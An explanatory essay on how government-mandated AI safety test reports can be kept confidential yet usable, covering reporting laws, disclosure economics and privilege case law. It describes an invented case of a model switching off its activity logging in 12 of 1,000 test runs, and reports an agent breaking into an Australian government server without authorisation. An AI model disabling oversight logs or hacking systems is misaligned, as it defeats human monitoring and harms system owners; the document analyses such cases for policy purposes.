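# Keeping mandated AI safety test reports to government confidential yet usable

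## What must AI developers report to governments, and how could a report get out?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Several laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations used in training. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them for serious risks, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it will escape its developer's control. Since 2025, governments have begun to require these companies to report some of their findings. A safety test report is any document that gives a government a developer's findings from testing or assessing a model for such risks, and the term includes incident reports.

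Once a government has a report, journalists, competitors, other agencies and the lawyers of anyone the model has hurt all have reasons to ask for it. A company that expects them to get it may test less or write less down, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Sealing the report might remove the fear of disclosure, but it would also keep the findings from the people at risk.

### What a safety test finds

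A safety test puts a model through a set of tasks and records what it does. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of the same model. The first has no safeguards and refuses nothing, so its results estimate the harm someone could do after getting round the safeguards. The second is the version that customers use, and its results show whether the safeguards work. A regulator needs both sets of results, because the second alone cannot distinguish a harmless model from one that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them. A company might reasonably offer the dangerous model through its own website, where it can restrict what users do, but should not publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because anyone could then remove the refusals.

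Published test results have often been too vague to evaluate. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company disclosures in early 2025 and found that Meta's public account of its chemical, biological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1 was a single sentence, which said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers could not tell which version Meta had tested, or how. The models in that review are now old, but publishing detailed results is still difficult because a full account of how testers got a model to do dangerous work is itself dangerous to publish. Bowen and colleagues therefore propose that companies give detailed methods and results to government bodies when security rules out publishing them.

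Other tests look at what a model does of its own accord while it carries out ordinary work. The example report, an invented case, is of this kind. A company puts a new model through 1,000 test runs. In 12 of them the model switches off its activity logging, the record from which people and monitoring software can later see what it did. The company now holds three documents:

- Document A is the raw results of the 1,000 runs.
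- Document B is a frank memo in which an engineer writes that the safeguard against this behaviour is inadequate.
- Document C is a lawyer's assessment of the company's liability if the behaviour harms someone.

The company must file a summary with the government. It could write, without lying, that testers saw isolated logging irregularities, but a regulator could do very little with that. A candid summary would give the count, the circumstances and the engineer's opinion. Twelve in 1,000 is 1.2%, and allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 0.6% and 2.1%. If real use resembled the tests, a model doing a million tasks a day would switch off its logging in between 6,000 and 21,000 of them. A regulator could base a decision on that estimate.

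### Why governments ask before anything has gone wrong

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's law, describes an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong policy, but waiting for proof of harm may leave people exposed to it. Reporting duties offer a partial way out, because they produce evidence without yet specifying what a safe model must look like. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence, which government bodies can check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, first outlined this approach for frontier AI, under the motto "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should draw on testing and modelling as well as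 on observed harm. They also want incident reporting, since even perfectly designed safety rules will not prevent every bad outcome.

California was the first American state to act. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, according to Center Forward (2026). The law aims at catastrophic risk, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* defines as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois also requires an independent audit, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* identifies as the main difference from the other two. The European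 Union's AI Act also imposes assessment and reporting duties on the makers of the largest general-purpose models. At the federal level, the United States so far has only a bill, the FRONTIER Act, and testing that developers agree to voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center still expects California, New York and Illinois to shape national practice, because many developers will probably comply with the strictest common standard.

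### What late reporting cost in Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI's researchers set an internal model to work on a question about public spending on medicine. The model was acting as an agent, taking steps on the internet by itself, and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. A timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawn from government emails and text messages, puts the break-in between about four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian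 time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called it the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for public tip-offs. Staff there noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. For twelve weeks, a government server had accepted commands without a password, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Nobody at the agency knew about the flaw in that time, although OpenAI knew for at least the last four weeks.

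The damage seems to have been small. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September, Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the breach had affected any individual or that the agency's wider network had been compromised. That was largely luck, since the same delay over a flaw in a system holding patient records would have done far more harm. Albanese complained about the delay and the way the notice was given. The official inquiry that followed, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, written in the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the manner of the notice inadequate. It observed that developers can see more of their models' behaviour and emerging risks than anyone else, and recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines.

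OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company said it had waited so that it could investigate and give the government a full account, and that it conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The company did not mention lawsuits or publicity in that explanation, so the case is poor evidence of a chilling effect, though it is good evidence of the harm delay can do. The case also shows a company setting its own threshold for what to report. OpenAI's agents had also breached two state bodies, in New South Wales and Victoria, but the company judged that the attempt on the health institute did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access".

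A legal deadline would have helped, though perhaps less than its supporters hope. Services Australia has long been required to report data breaches to the country's privacy regulator. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* quotes an audit of 165 such notices, which found that the agency sent 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the Australian government's plans for an AI regulator that could punish companies for failing to notify it "rapidly".

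### Four ways out

A records request is the route open to anyone. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives every person a right to federal agency records unless one of nine exemptions applies, and the states and many other countries have similar laws. The released records may contain little detail. When Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, answered a request about data breach notices, it released a table of dates and rough numbers of people affected, with other details blacked out. A request also covers only what the government holds, which in the example report means the filed summary, unless the agency has asked for more.

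Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other, reaches further. Someone who sues the company over harm done by an unlogged agent can request documents A, B and C from the company's own files, whether or not the company ever sent them to a regulator. The filed summary matters here mostly because the plaintiff's lawyers can learn from it that 1,000 test runs took place and infer that somebody must have written them up.

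Onward sharing happens when the agency that receives a report passes it to another agency, a legislature, a state or a foreign government. It can be quick, and it is often the purpose of reporting. Services Australia told the national cyber security centre about OpenAI's email on the day it confirmed the flaw, and the responsible minister and the prime minister's office were told later. Slow sharing also drew criticism. By Information Age's count, nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute were told. But each recipient may have different secrecy rules from the agency that first received the report. On 23 November, at a senator's request, the minister made public almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident through parliament.

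The last way a report could get out is through a leak or a hack, which no legal rule can fully prevent. ABC News obtained the text of OpenAI's email to Services Australia, though it is unclear how. In the Medicare breach, an intruder read non-public files about spending statistics on a government server. Safety test reports would be more useful to an intruder, because they might describe which safeguards fail and how to make them fail.

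### Four protections that people confuse

Companies that worry about these routes ask for "protection", and the word covers at least four different things.

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Forbids whoever holds a document to show it to outsiders | The agency can read the document and fine the company because of it |
| Privilege | Lets the company keep certain communications, chiefly those seeking or giving legal advice, out of evidence and discovery | The other side can prove the underlying facts by other means |
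| Use limit | Restricts the purposes, such as penalties or lawsuits, for which anyone may use a reported finding | Newspapers can print the finding |
| Immunity | Frees the company from liability for the conduct itself | Everyone can read everything |

A document can have any one of these protections without the others. If the agency must keep the filed summary in the example report confidential, the public will not see the figure of 12 in 1,000, but the agency could still open enforcement proceedings based on it. If the summary has a use limit but no confidentiality, newspapers could publish the figure, but the agency may not base a penalty on it. Document C may well be privileged because a lawyer wrote it as legal advice. That privilege would not protect the fact that the model switched off its logging, which an engineer could still have to describe under oath.

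Each protection also addresses a different concern. Confidentiality helps a company worried about bad press or rivals studying its methods. It does little for a company worried about the regulator, which already has the report, but a use limit does help there. Immunity goes much further than the other three. Under it, someone harmed by the model could obtain all three documents, prove that the company knew its safeguard was inadequate, and still receive no compensation.

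## Does a duty to report make companies test less or write less down?

A company can report only what it knows, so a duty to report may give it a reason to test less. Or it may keep testing but take more care over what its staff write down. Economic theory deals mostly with reduced testing, while the best field evidence, from companies that were hacked, points mostly to more care over what gets written down.

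### Why a seller might prefer not to know

Economists have studied this problem using products whose quality buyers cannot see. Suppose a product is worth $100 to buyers if it is safe and $40 if it is not, and the two are equally likely. Buyers who know nothing more will pay $70.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, considered sellers who can test their products for free. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth $100 or $40 to buyers. If the law does not require disclosure, then because testing is free, buyers assume that a silent seller tested and got the bad result, and they offer only $40. The seller does better to test and publish. If the law requires sellers to disclose any result they have, buyers can believe that a silent seller has not tested, and they will pay $70. Testing would bring the seller $100 or $40 with equal chance,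 which also averages $70, so a seller that dislikes risk will not test. The disclosure rule can therefore leave buyers knowing less about the product.

Real tests cost money, and they cost some companies more than others. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) builds its model on that assumption. Buyers then have less reason to assume the worst about a silent seller, who may never have tested. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth $100 or $40, and half the sellers can test cheaply and do. When disclosure is voluntary, sellers with good results publish them, and sellers with bad results stay silent, as do those who never tested. Two-thirds of the silent sellers are untested, with products worth $70 on average, and one-third have a $40 product, so buyers pay a silent seller $60. A test gives a seller an even chance of earning $100 instead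 of $60, so it is worth $20 to the seller. When disclosure is compulsory, the test is worth nothing to the seller, because sellers who test earn $70 on average, the same as those who don't.

In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a company also adjusts its price based on what it learns, so a test still has some value to the company when disclosure is compulsory, but always less than when it is voluntary. If demand falls in a straight line as price rises, a test under compulsory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the company as to society. Companies will then skip some tests whose value to society exceeds their cost.

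Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on the costs and risks involved. Aghamolla and Matsuno (2026), in *Mandatory vs. voluntary disclosure in the dynamic market for lemons*, also find that letting sellers withhold bad news can raise welfare in a market where they may conceal their past trades. But the advantage of voluntary disclosure that Polinsky and Shavell identify comes from companies testing more and publishing the favourable results, while the bad results stay hidden. Regulators ask for AI safety reports mainly to get the bad results, so this advantage is of little use to them.

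The model also leaves out the possibility that a company makes its product safer after learning how dangerous it is. An AI developer can retrain its system or add a safeguard, so a test may protect people even if nobody outside the company hears of it. Skipping a test is therefore probably more harmful for AI than in the model.

Companies also have less reason to volunteer information if buyers do not treat silence as a warning, which would make the case for compulsory disclosure stronger than the older theory implies. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, in which people with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news.

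Polinsky and Shavell point out that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing, because it could then require the tests as well as the disclosure. Existing rules require only some tests. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but need not test for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test against a flame for 30 minutes but need not test for longer. Rules like these would be harder to write for AI models, since the relevant dangers change with each generation.

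### Secrecy, penalties and cheap tests

Some invented figures show how the incentives fit together. A test costs a company c and has a probability q of finding a defect. Fixing the defect is worth v to the company. The finding then gets out with probability p, and if it does, the company loses L through lawsuits and lost business. The company tests if

q(v − pL) > c.

Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding a defect. Fixing the defect is worth $50 million, but the company loses $200 million if the finding gets out. If the chance of the finding getting out is 10%, the expected benefit before paying for the test is 0.2 × (50 − 20), or $6 million. That is more than the test costs, so the company tests. At a 50% chance, the expected benefit is 0.2 × (50 − 100), or minus $10 million, so the company doesn't test. The company breaks even on testing when the chance of the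 finding getting out is 20%.

Now the government adds a penalty F for not testing, which it manages to impose with probability d. By testing, the company avoids an expected penalty of dF, so it tests if

q(v − pL) + dF > c.

With a $50 million penalty and a 30% chance of detection, dF is $15 million. Even if the finding has a 50% chance of leaking, the left side is now $5 million, so the company once again chooses to test. Each extra ten percentage points of leak risk lowers the value of testing by $4 million, which the government can offset by raising expected penalties by the same amount, and to that extent secrecy and enforcement are substitutes.

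They are only partial substitutes, because a company can satisfy a duty to test with a bad test. Suppose a shallow test costs $0.5 million and has a 2% chance of finding the defect, and the regulator cannot tell it from the thorough one. The table gives the company's expected gain from each test, net of its cost, compared with not testing.

| Situation | Thorough test | Shallow test | What the company does |
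|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance the finding gets out, no penalty | +$4 million | +$0.1 million | Tests thoroughly |
| 50% chance, no penalty | −$12 million | −$1.5 million | Does not test |
| 50% chance, with the penalty | +$3 million | +$13.5 million | Runs the shallow test |

The penalty makes the company run a test, but the test will probably miss the defect. Secrecy gives the company a reason to test thoroughly, provided that fixing the defect is worth something to it. If the defect would hurt only strangers, that value, v, may be close to zero, in which case secrecy alone will not make the company test at all.

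In 2000, the economists Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico analysed a similar problem with companies that audit their own compliance with environmental law. They concluded that fines should depend on how hard a company had looked for violations. Regulators often cannot observe that effort, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested judging it by how the violation came to light and whether the company disclosed and corrected it. An inspector who could read an AI company's test plans and raw results might judge the effort directly, which would make shallow testing less attractive.

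### Why a company that tests may still write vaguely

Once a company has found a defect, it can often fix it without describing it frankly on paper, because the engineers already know about it. A frank memo helps later staff and makes the repair more reliable, but a plaintiff's lawyer can quote it. Suppose the memo makes the fix worth $10 million more, and the company could lose $200 million in a lawsuit. Writing the memo then leaves the company worse off on average if it raises the chance of that loss by more than five percentage points.

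A penalty for not testing doesn't change a company's incentive to keep vague records, because a company with vague records has still tested. The company in the example report has run its 1,000 tests, so it would owe no such penalty. It could still ask the engineer to explain the inadequate safeguard in a meeting rather than in writing, so document B would never exist. Its summary to the government could then refer to "isolated logging irregularities", and an inspector who read the company's files would find nothing more candid.

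Companies can also build vagueness into the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers who choose what to test for and whether to publish the result. It finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market. The company in the example report might require its model to keep logging on in at least 95% of runs. The model did so in 98.8%, so the company could truthfully report a pass and leave out the 12 failures. The paper finds that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard. In the example, the model would fail if the standard were 99%.

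### What lawyers do after a hack

The closest evidence from practice concerns cybersecurity. When hackers break into an American company, a lawyer usually takes charge of the response and helps hire the technical investigators, partly in the hope that legal privilege will cover what they find. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) examined the effects of this practice through 69 interviews conducted from 2020 to 2022. The interviewees were 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance business and five others, according to a companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023).

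Of the 23 lawyers whom the interviewers asked in detail about confidentiality, none always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than one time in twenty, because writing one would mean having to "document all the screw ups". Many lawyers blamed recent court rulings that had forced companies to hand such reports to plaintiffs. One said that about three-quarters of cases produced a written report before a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, and that at most a quarter do now.

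Several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they were least likely to want a report when a company's security had been very poor or when a lawsuit seemed likely. The worst failures are therefore the least well documented, although other companies could learn the most from them. A regulator who relied on the reports that do exist would think security was better than it is.

Where lawyers did allow a report, they edited it. One asked for no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled two or three days of argument with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator proposes nine improvements and the company makes three, a plaintiff can argue after the next break-in that one of the other six would have prevented it.

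Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was good enough, but investigators mostly disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and that the employee who hears the advice may soon leave. Others said technical staff use written findings to persuade senior managers to pay for repairs. Woods and colleagues did not try to measure the effect on security, because they doubted that interviewees could isolate it and thought people might be reluctant to blame their own profession.

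All this happened after something had gone wrong. AI safety tests mostly take place beforehand, so they are more like the security audits and trial attacks that companies commission to find weaknesses before hackers do. For audits and trial attacks, the interviews give much less support to the fear that companies will stop looking for weaknesses. Most interviewees considered that danger more theoretical than real, because preventing a break-in is worth far more to a company than keeping one document from a future plaintiff. In the worked example's terms, they thought v was large and p was small.

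Some lawyers still weakened the records. Several tried to prevent audits that showed their clients' security in a bad light. One, faced with a terrible result, told the testers to leave their report as a draft. Another said that particularly negative reports never reached the client. Lawyers had a reason for some of this editing, since security firms may exaggerate weaknesses to sell repairs. But a company that never receives the worst findings cannot act on them or report them.

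The study is limited evidence about AI. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what caused it, and they did not speak to companies' own general counsel. Some of the habits they describe seem to come from the insurance business, which sends thousands of cases a year to a few law firms that handle them by formula. The lawyers worried mainly about plaintiffs, but when a regulator had broad powers over the client, some asked for a written report to show that the company was taking the incident seriously. A duty to report to a strong regulator might therefore lead companies to write more down. Weak regulators cannot count on that. One told the interviewers that officials ask for reports only "half-heartedly", because usually nobody has written one.

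The legal advice has changed little since. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) describes a "Catch-22". Good security practice favours hiring investigators before a break-in, so that they already know the company's systems, but using the same firm afterwards may weaken the company's claim to privilege. Guidance on JD Supra, a website that carries law firms' articles, warns that courts tend to treat reports full of technical findings and recommended repairs as ordinary business documents. It recommends narrowly circulated legal memos. An AI developer that followed this advice would keep its most useful findings from many of the people who could act on them.

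Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for the response to a cyberattack and a duty to disclose specific technical evidence about the attack. They would not extend the privilege to security work done before an attack, because they found little evidence that fear of disclosure was distorting that work. By the same reasoning, their study supports protecting investigations of AI incidents more than it supports a general privilege for safety tests.

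### Environmental audits and AI developers

Environmental law offers evidence on whether companies will report themselves. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations, and several states have added privilege or immunity for self-audits. In a 2008 study of disclosures under the federal programme, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement or if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed.

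That fits the worked example, in which pressure and protection both favour candour. But the protection here was immunity, which goes well beyond keeping a report confidential, so the result does not show that confidentiality alone would have worked. A count of disclosures also cannot show whether companies looked harder or only reported more of what they already knew.

None of these studies measured what AI developers do. To detect a chilling effect, a researcher would need to know how many tests each company ran, and how fully its staff recorded the results, before and after a reporting law took effect. Outsiders can rarely see either. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in the industry in June 2025, with no settled norms for what companies should publish. That finding and Meta's one-sentence account of its weapons testing both came before California's law took effect, so a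 vague public report in 2026 is weak evidence that the duty to report made the company vague.

### Fear of liability can also make companies careful

Lawsuits can also give a company a reason to test, though the worked example counts them only as a cost of finding a defect. If an untested model hurts people, the company may have to pay them, and a test that prevents the harm saves that money. Suppose this raises the value of the fix from $50 million to $120 million. Even with a 50% chance that the finding gets out, the company's expected benefit from testing is 0.2 × (120 − 100), or $4 million, which is more than the test's $2 million cost. A law that removed this liability to encourage testing could take away the company's main reason to test.

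Polinsky and Shavell find a similar effect in their model when companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, however careful they have been. Buyers then know that they will be compensated, so news about risk no longer affects sales, and a duty to disclose no longer discourages testing. This depends on the company being able to pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cause more harm than any industry could pay for. The result also assumes that the victims are customers, but someone who dies in an attack planned with a model's help may never have used the model.

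Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough records lower a responsible developer's legal risk. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, so a company can be negligent even if it follows common practice. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owners were held liable for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. An AI company without test records might similarly struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. They also cite nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability. Their case for AI rests on comparisons with other industries, and they have no data on how developers respond to the threat of lawsuits.

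Work on financial disclosure suggests that the threat of lawsuits can both discourage and encourage disclosure. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) modelled companies that risk being sued for hiding bad news from investors. The risk led them to publish less good news, but stricter law could still be an efficient way to get companies to disclose more overall.

The breach lawyers and Kierans and colleagues could both be right, because the legal effect of a record depends on what the company does next. In the example report, document B is evidence of care if the company reads it and repairs the safeguard before release, but it proves that the company knew about the problem if the model is released unrepaired and someone is hurt. A company therefore fears document B most when it expects to leave the problem alone or cannot yet tell whether a repair will work.

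## Are safety test results privileged in the first place?

A company that holds a frank memo like document B will want to know whether it can withhold the memo from people who sue. Much of the debate about confidential reporting concerns selective waiver, the doctrine that a company may show a privileged document to a regulator and still withhold it from everyone else. But selective waiver can only preserve a privilege that already exists, so a company loses no privilege by filing a document that a plaintiff could have obtained anyway. Most safety test results are not privileged, because engineers produce them to build and release a product, and the main American privileges protect legal advice and preparation for lawsuits.

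### Legal advice and the facts behind it

Attorney-client privilege protects exchanges about legal advice only if the client and lawyer keep them confidential. The leading case on how the privilege applies to companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to its managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other employees. The tax authority demanded the questionnaire answers and the interview notes. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees can also get a company into legal trouble and often have information its lawyers need.

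The Court added that the privilege protects communications, not facts. An employee may refuse to say what she told the lawyer, but she may not withhold a fact just because she also told it to the lawyer. The tax authority could still question Upjohn's employees itself, and it had already interviewed about 25 of them. The rule lets a plaintiff ask witnesses what they know, but it does not give the plaintiff access to the lawyer's file. Some litigants read too much into it. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who relied on the rule to demand the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint.

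The written record matters more for AI tests than it did for the bribes in *Upjohn*, because nobody can recall 1,000 test runs from memory. *Fisher v. United States* (1976) helps plaintiffs obtain that record. The Supreme Court held that papers a plaintiff or the government could have obtained from a client do not become privileged when the client gives them to a lawyer. So if an AI company tests a model for its own purposes and then copies the logs to its legal department, the logs do not become privileged.

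When a document has both a legal and a business purpose, most federal courts decide whether it is privileged by asking which purpose was primary. The D.C. Circuit loosened that test in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014). The trial judge had ordered a military contractor to hand over records of its internal investigation into alleged fraud by its staff, because contracting regulations and company policy would have led to an investigation anyway, according to WilmerHale's *DC Circuit Issues Major Ruling Affirming Broad Applicability of Attorney Client Privilege*. The appeals court reversed, holding that it was enough for legal advice to be "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, adopted the primary-purpose test and left open whether it would ever accept the looser version.

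State law may be stricter still. Most injured people would sue under state law, and the state's rules on attorney-client privilege would then apply even in federal court. Illinois, one of the three states with a frontier AI law, still uses a version of the senior-staff test that the Supreme Court rejected in *Upjohn*.

The privilege can also cover an expert who helps the lawyer understand something technical. This idea comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court compared an accountant at a tax law firm to an interpreter. A lawyer who cannot read a client's accounts needs someone to explain them, and the client should not lose the privilege by talking to that person. But the privilege does not apply if the client wants the accountant's own advice. An engineer who explains test logs to a company's lawyer might therefore qualify, but one whom the company asks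 whether a safeguard works would not.

### Documents that would exist anyway

Work product is material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The Supreme Court first protected it in 1947, fearing that otherwise "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". The protection is weaker than attorney-client privilege because a plaintiff can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere, although courts guard a lawyer's own opinions much more closely. Someone suing an AI developer could often show such a need for test logs, because outsiders usually cannot rerun the tests on a version of the model that lacks safeguards or that the company has withdrawn.

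Routine safety tests rarely qualify for work-product protection. Federal courts in Virginia and elsewhere require that a lawsuit was a real likelihood when the document was written, and that the document would not have existed in much the same form without that prospect. A test before release usually fails the first condition because nobody has been hurt yet. A test required by law fails the second too. The official notes to the federal rule on work product exclude material that a company assembles under "public requirements unrelated to litigation". In *United States v. Richey* (2011), the Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to an appraisal that some taxpayers had attached to their return. Tax law required the appraisal, so they would have needed it even without a dispute with the tax authority.

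A company's best answer to this is *Kellogg Brown & Root*. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Upholds Protection of Attorney Client Privilege in Internal Investigations* explains that the court said attorney-client privilege could apply even if a statute or regulation required the company's compliance programme. An AI company could therefore argue that a reporting law does not remove the privilege from everything its lawyers do to comply. That argument is probably right for an engineer's answers to a lawyer working out what the law requires. It is much less persuasive for the filed summary, which the company wrote for the government to read rather than as a confidential message to its lawyer. It also does not help with tests that engineers would have run without a lawyer involved.

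### Which breach reports stayed secret

The closest precedents concern reports that security firms write after a hack. In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report by Mandiant, a security firm. Capital One had kept Mandiant on contract since 2015 so that it could respond quickly to an attack. When the bank discovered a breach in July 2019, it hired a law firm, which signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same services on the same payment terms. The only change was that Mandiant would now take direction from the lawyers and send them its report.

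The judge agreed that lawsuits were very likely by then, so the report passed the first part of the test. It failed the second because Capital One could not show that Mandiant would have written anything different without the lawyers. The bank had paid the original retainer from a budget for "business critical" expenses. It had also sent the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The judge treated this sharing as evidence that the bank needed the report for business and regulatory reasons, and did not have to decide whether the bank had also waived protection. Capital One objected that the ruling would push companies to go without a security firm on retainer or to hire an unfamiliar one after an attack. The judge replied that a company could use separate firms, teams or contracts for the legal work.

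The law firm Clark Hill tried something similar and still lost. A Chinese dissident sued it after hackers took his information. Clark Hill argued that its usual security firm had investigated for business purposes, while a second firm, Duff & Phelps, had worked for its lawyers. In January 2021 a federal judge in Washington found little evidence that the first investigation had produced comparable findings. Clark Hill had shared the Duff & Phelps report with its technical staff and the FBI, and the report contained pages of advice on improving security. The judge also rejected the *Kovel* argument, because Clark Hill had wanted the investigators for their security expertise.

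Rutter's, a convenience store chain, lost in a federal court in Pennsylvania that July. Its lawyers had hired the investigators, but the contract described the job as finding out whether anyone had taken sensitive data and, if so, how much. The company's own witness testified that he was not contemplating lawsuits at the time. The judge concluded that Rutter's had wanted facts about a possible breach, which it would have needed whether or not anyone sued.

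Courts let Target and Experian withhold reports on their data breaches. After hackers stole customers' card details from Target, a retailer, one team investigated the breach for ordinary business purposes and a separate team worked for Target's lawyers. In 2015 a federal judge in Minnesota read the disputed documents privately and protected most of the second team's work. Experian, a credit bureau, won a similar ruling in California in 2017. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the breach, had worked for Experian before, but on separate work, and Experian's lawyers did not give the full report to the staff responding to the breach.

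Courts protected reports more readily when another team had done the business investigation or when few people outside the legal team saw the findings. The Experian ruling is worrying for safety because the company strengthened its legal position by keeping the full report from the people doing the repairs.

### Can a lawyer-led red team be privileged?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults before others do. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke advise companies to use two teams, as Target did. One would test how well the model performs, and the other, preferably under outside lawyers, would look for legal risks. They think privilege would probably cover the second team's work if its contracts and reports show a legal purpose and few people see the results. Their examples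 are a model that reproduces copyrighted text and one that discriminates between job applicants. Both require someone to judge the output against a legal standard, so a lawyer has a real role in the test. But it takes no legal training to see that a model has switched off its activity logging, and a company would want to know about that even if nobody could sue.

Courts have since ruled on AI records, with different results. In October 2025 a magistrate judge in New York, who handles pretrial disputes, rejected most of OpenAI's privilege claims in a copyright lawsuit. Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* describes a spreadsheet of prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI said its staff and lawyers had produced it after in-house lawyers told them to work together on copyright compliance. The spreadsheet had no confidentiality label or comments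 from a lawyer. Two entries suggested contacting the lawyers, but the judge still considered it a business document.

OpenAI also had to hand over most of the disputed staff messages about training and technical risks. In some messages about "model safety and training", employees discussed ignoring legal advice without saying what it was, so the messages revealed nothing privileged. The judge protected passages that repeated legal advice. She reviewed one chat channel message by message, refusing to protect all of it merely because the company's general counsel had ordered its creation. In February 2026 a district judge set aside a separate order in the same case, but that order concerned whether OpenAI had waived privilege over communications with its lawyers (JD Supra, *Privilege Preserved*).

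The best ruling for AI companies so far came in May 2026, in a case against Workday, which sells hiring software. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system and got none. He and other applicants allege that its AI discriminates, and asked for the company's bias tests. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in California held that the test data, the code and the results were all privileged. Her reasons, quoted by Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, were that Workday's lawyers had "curated" the data, the tests were for legal advice rather than a business purpose, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator.

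The applicants had argued that test data are facts, which *Upjohn* leaves open to discovery. The judge relied instead on a 2004 case from Georgia, which Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* describes. The court there had separated raw data, which are not privileged, from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it, which can reveal the lawyer's thinking. That is a good reason to withhold a test's design but a weaker one to withhold every result, since a company could usually disclose how often its product failed without revealing much about its lawyers' reasoning. District Judge Rita Lin let the decision stand in June, finding it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous". Clear error is a deferential standard, and other courts are free to disagree.

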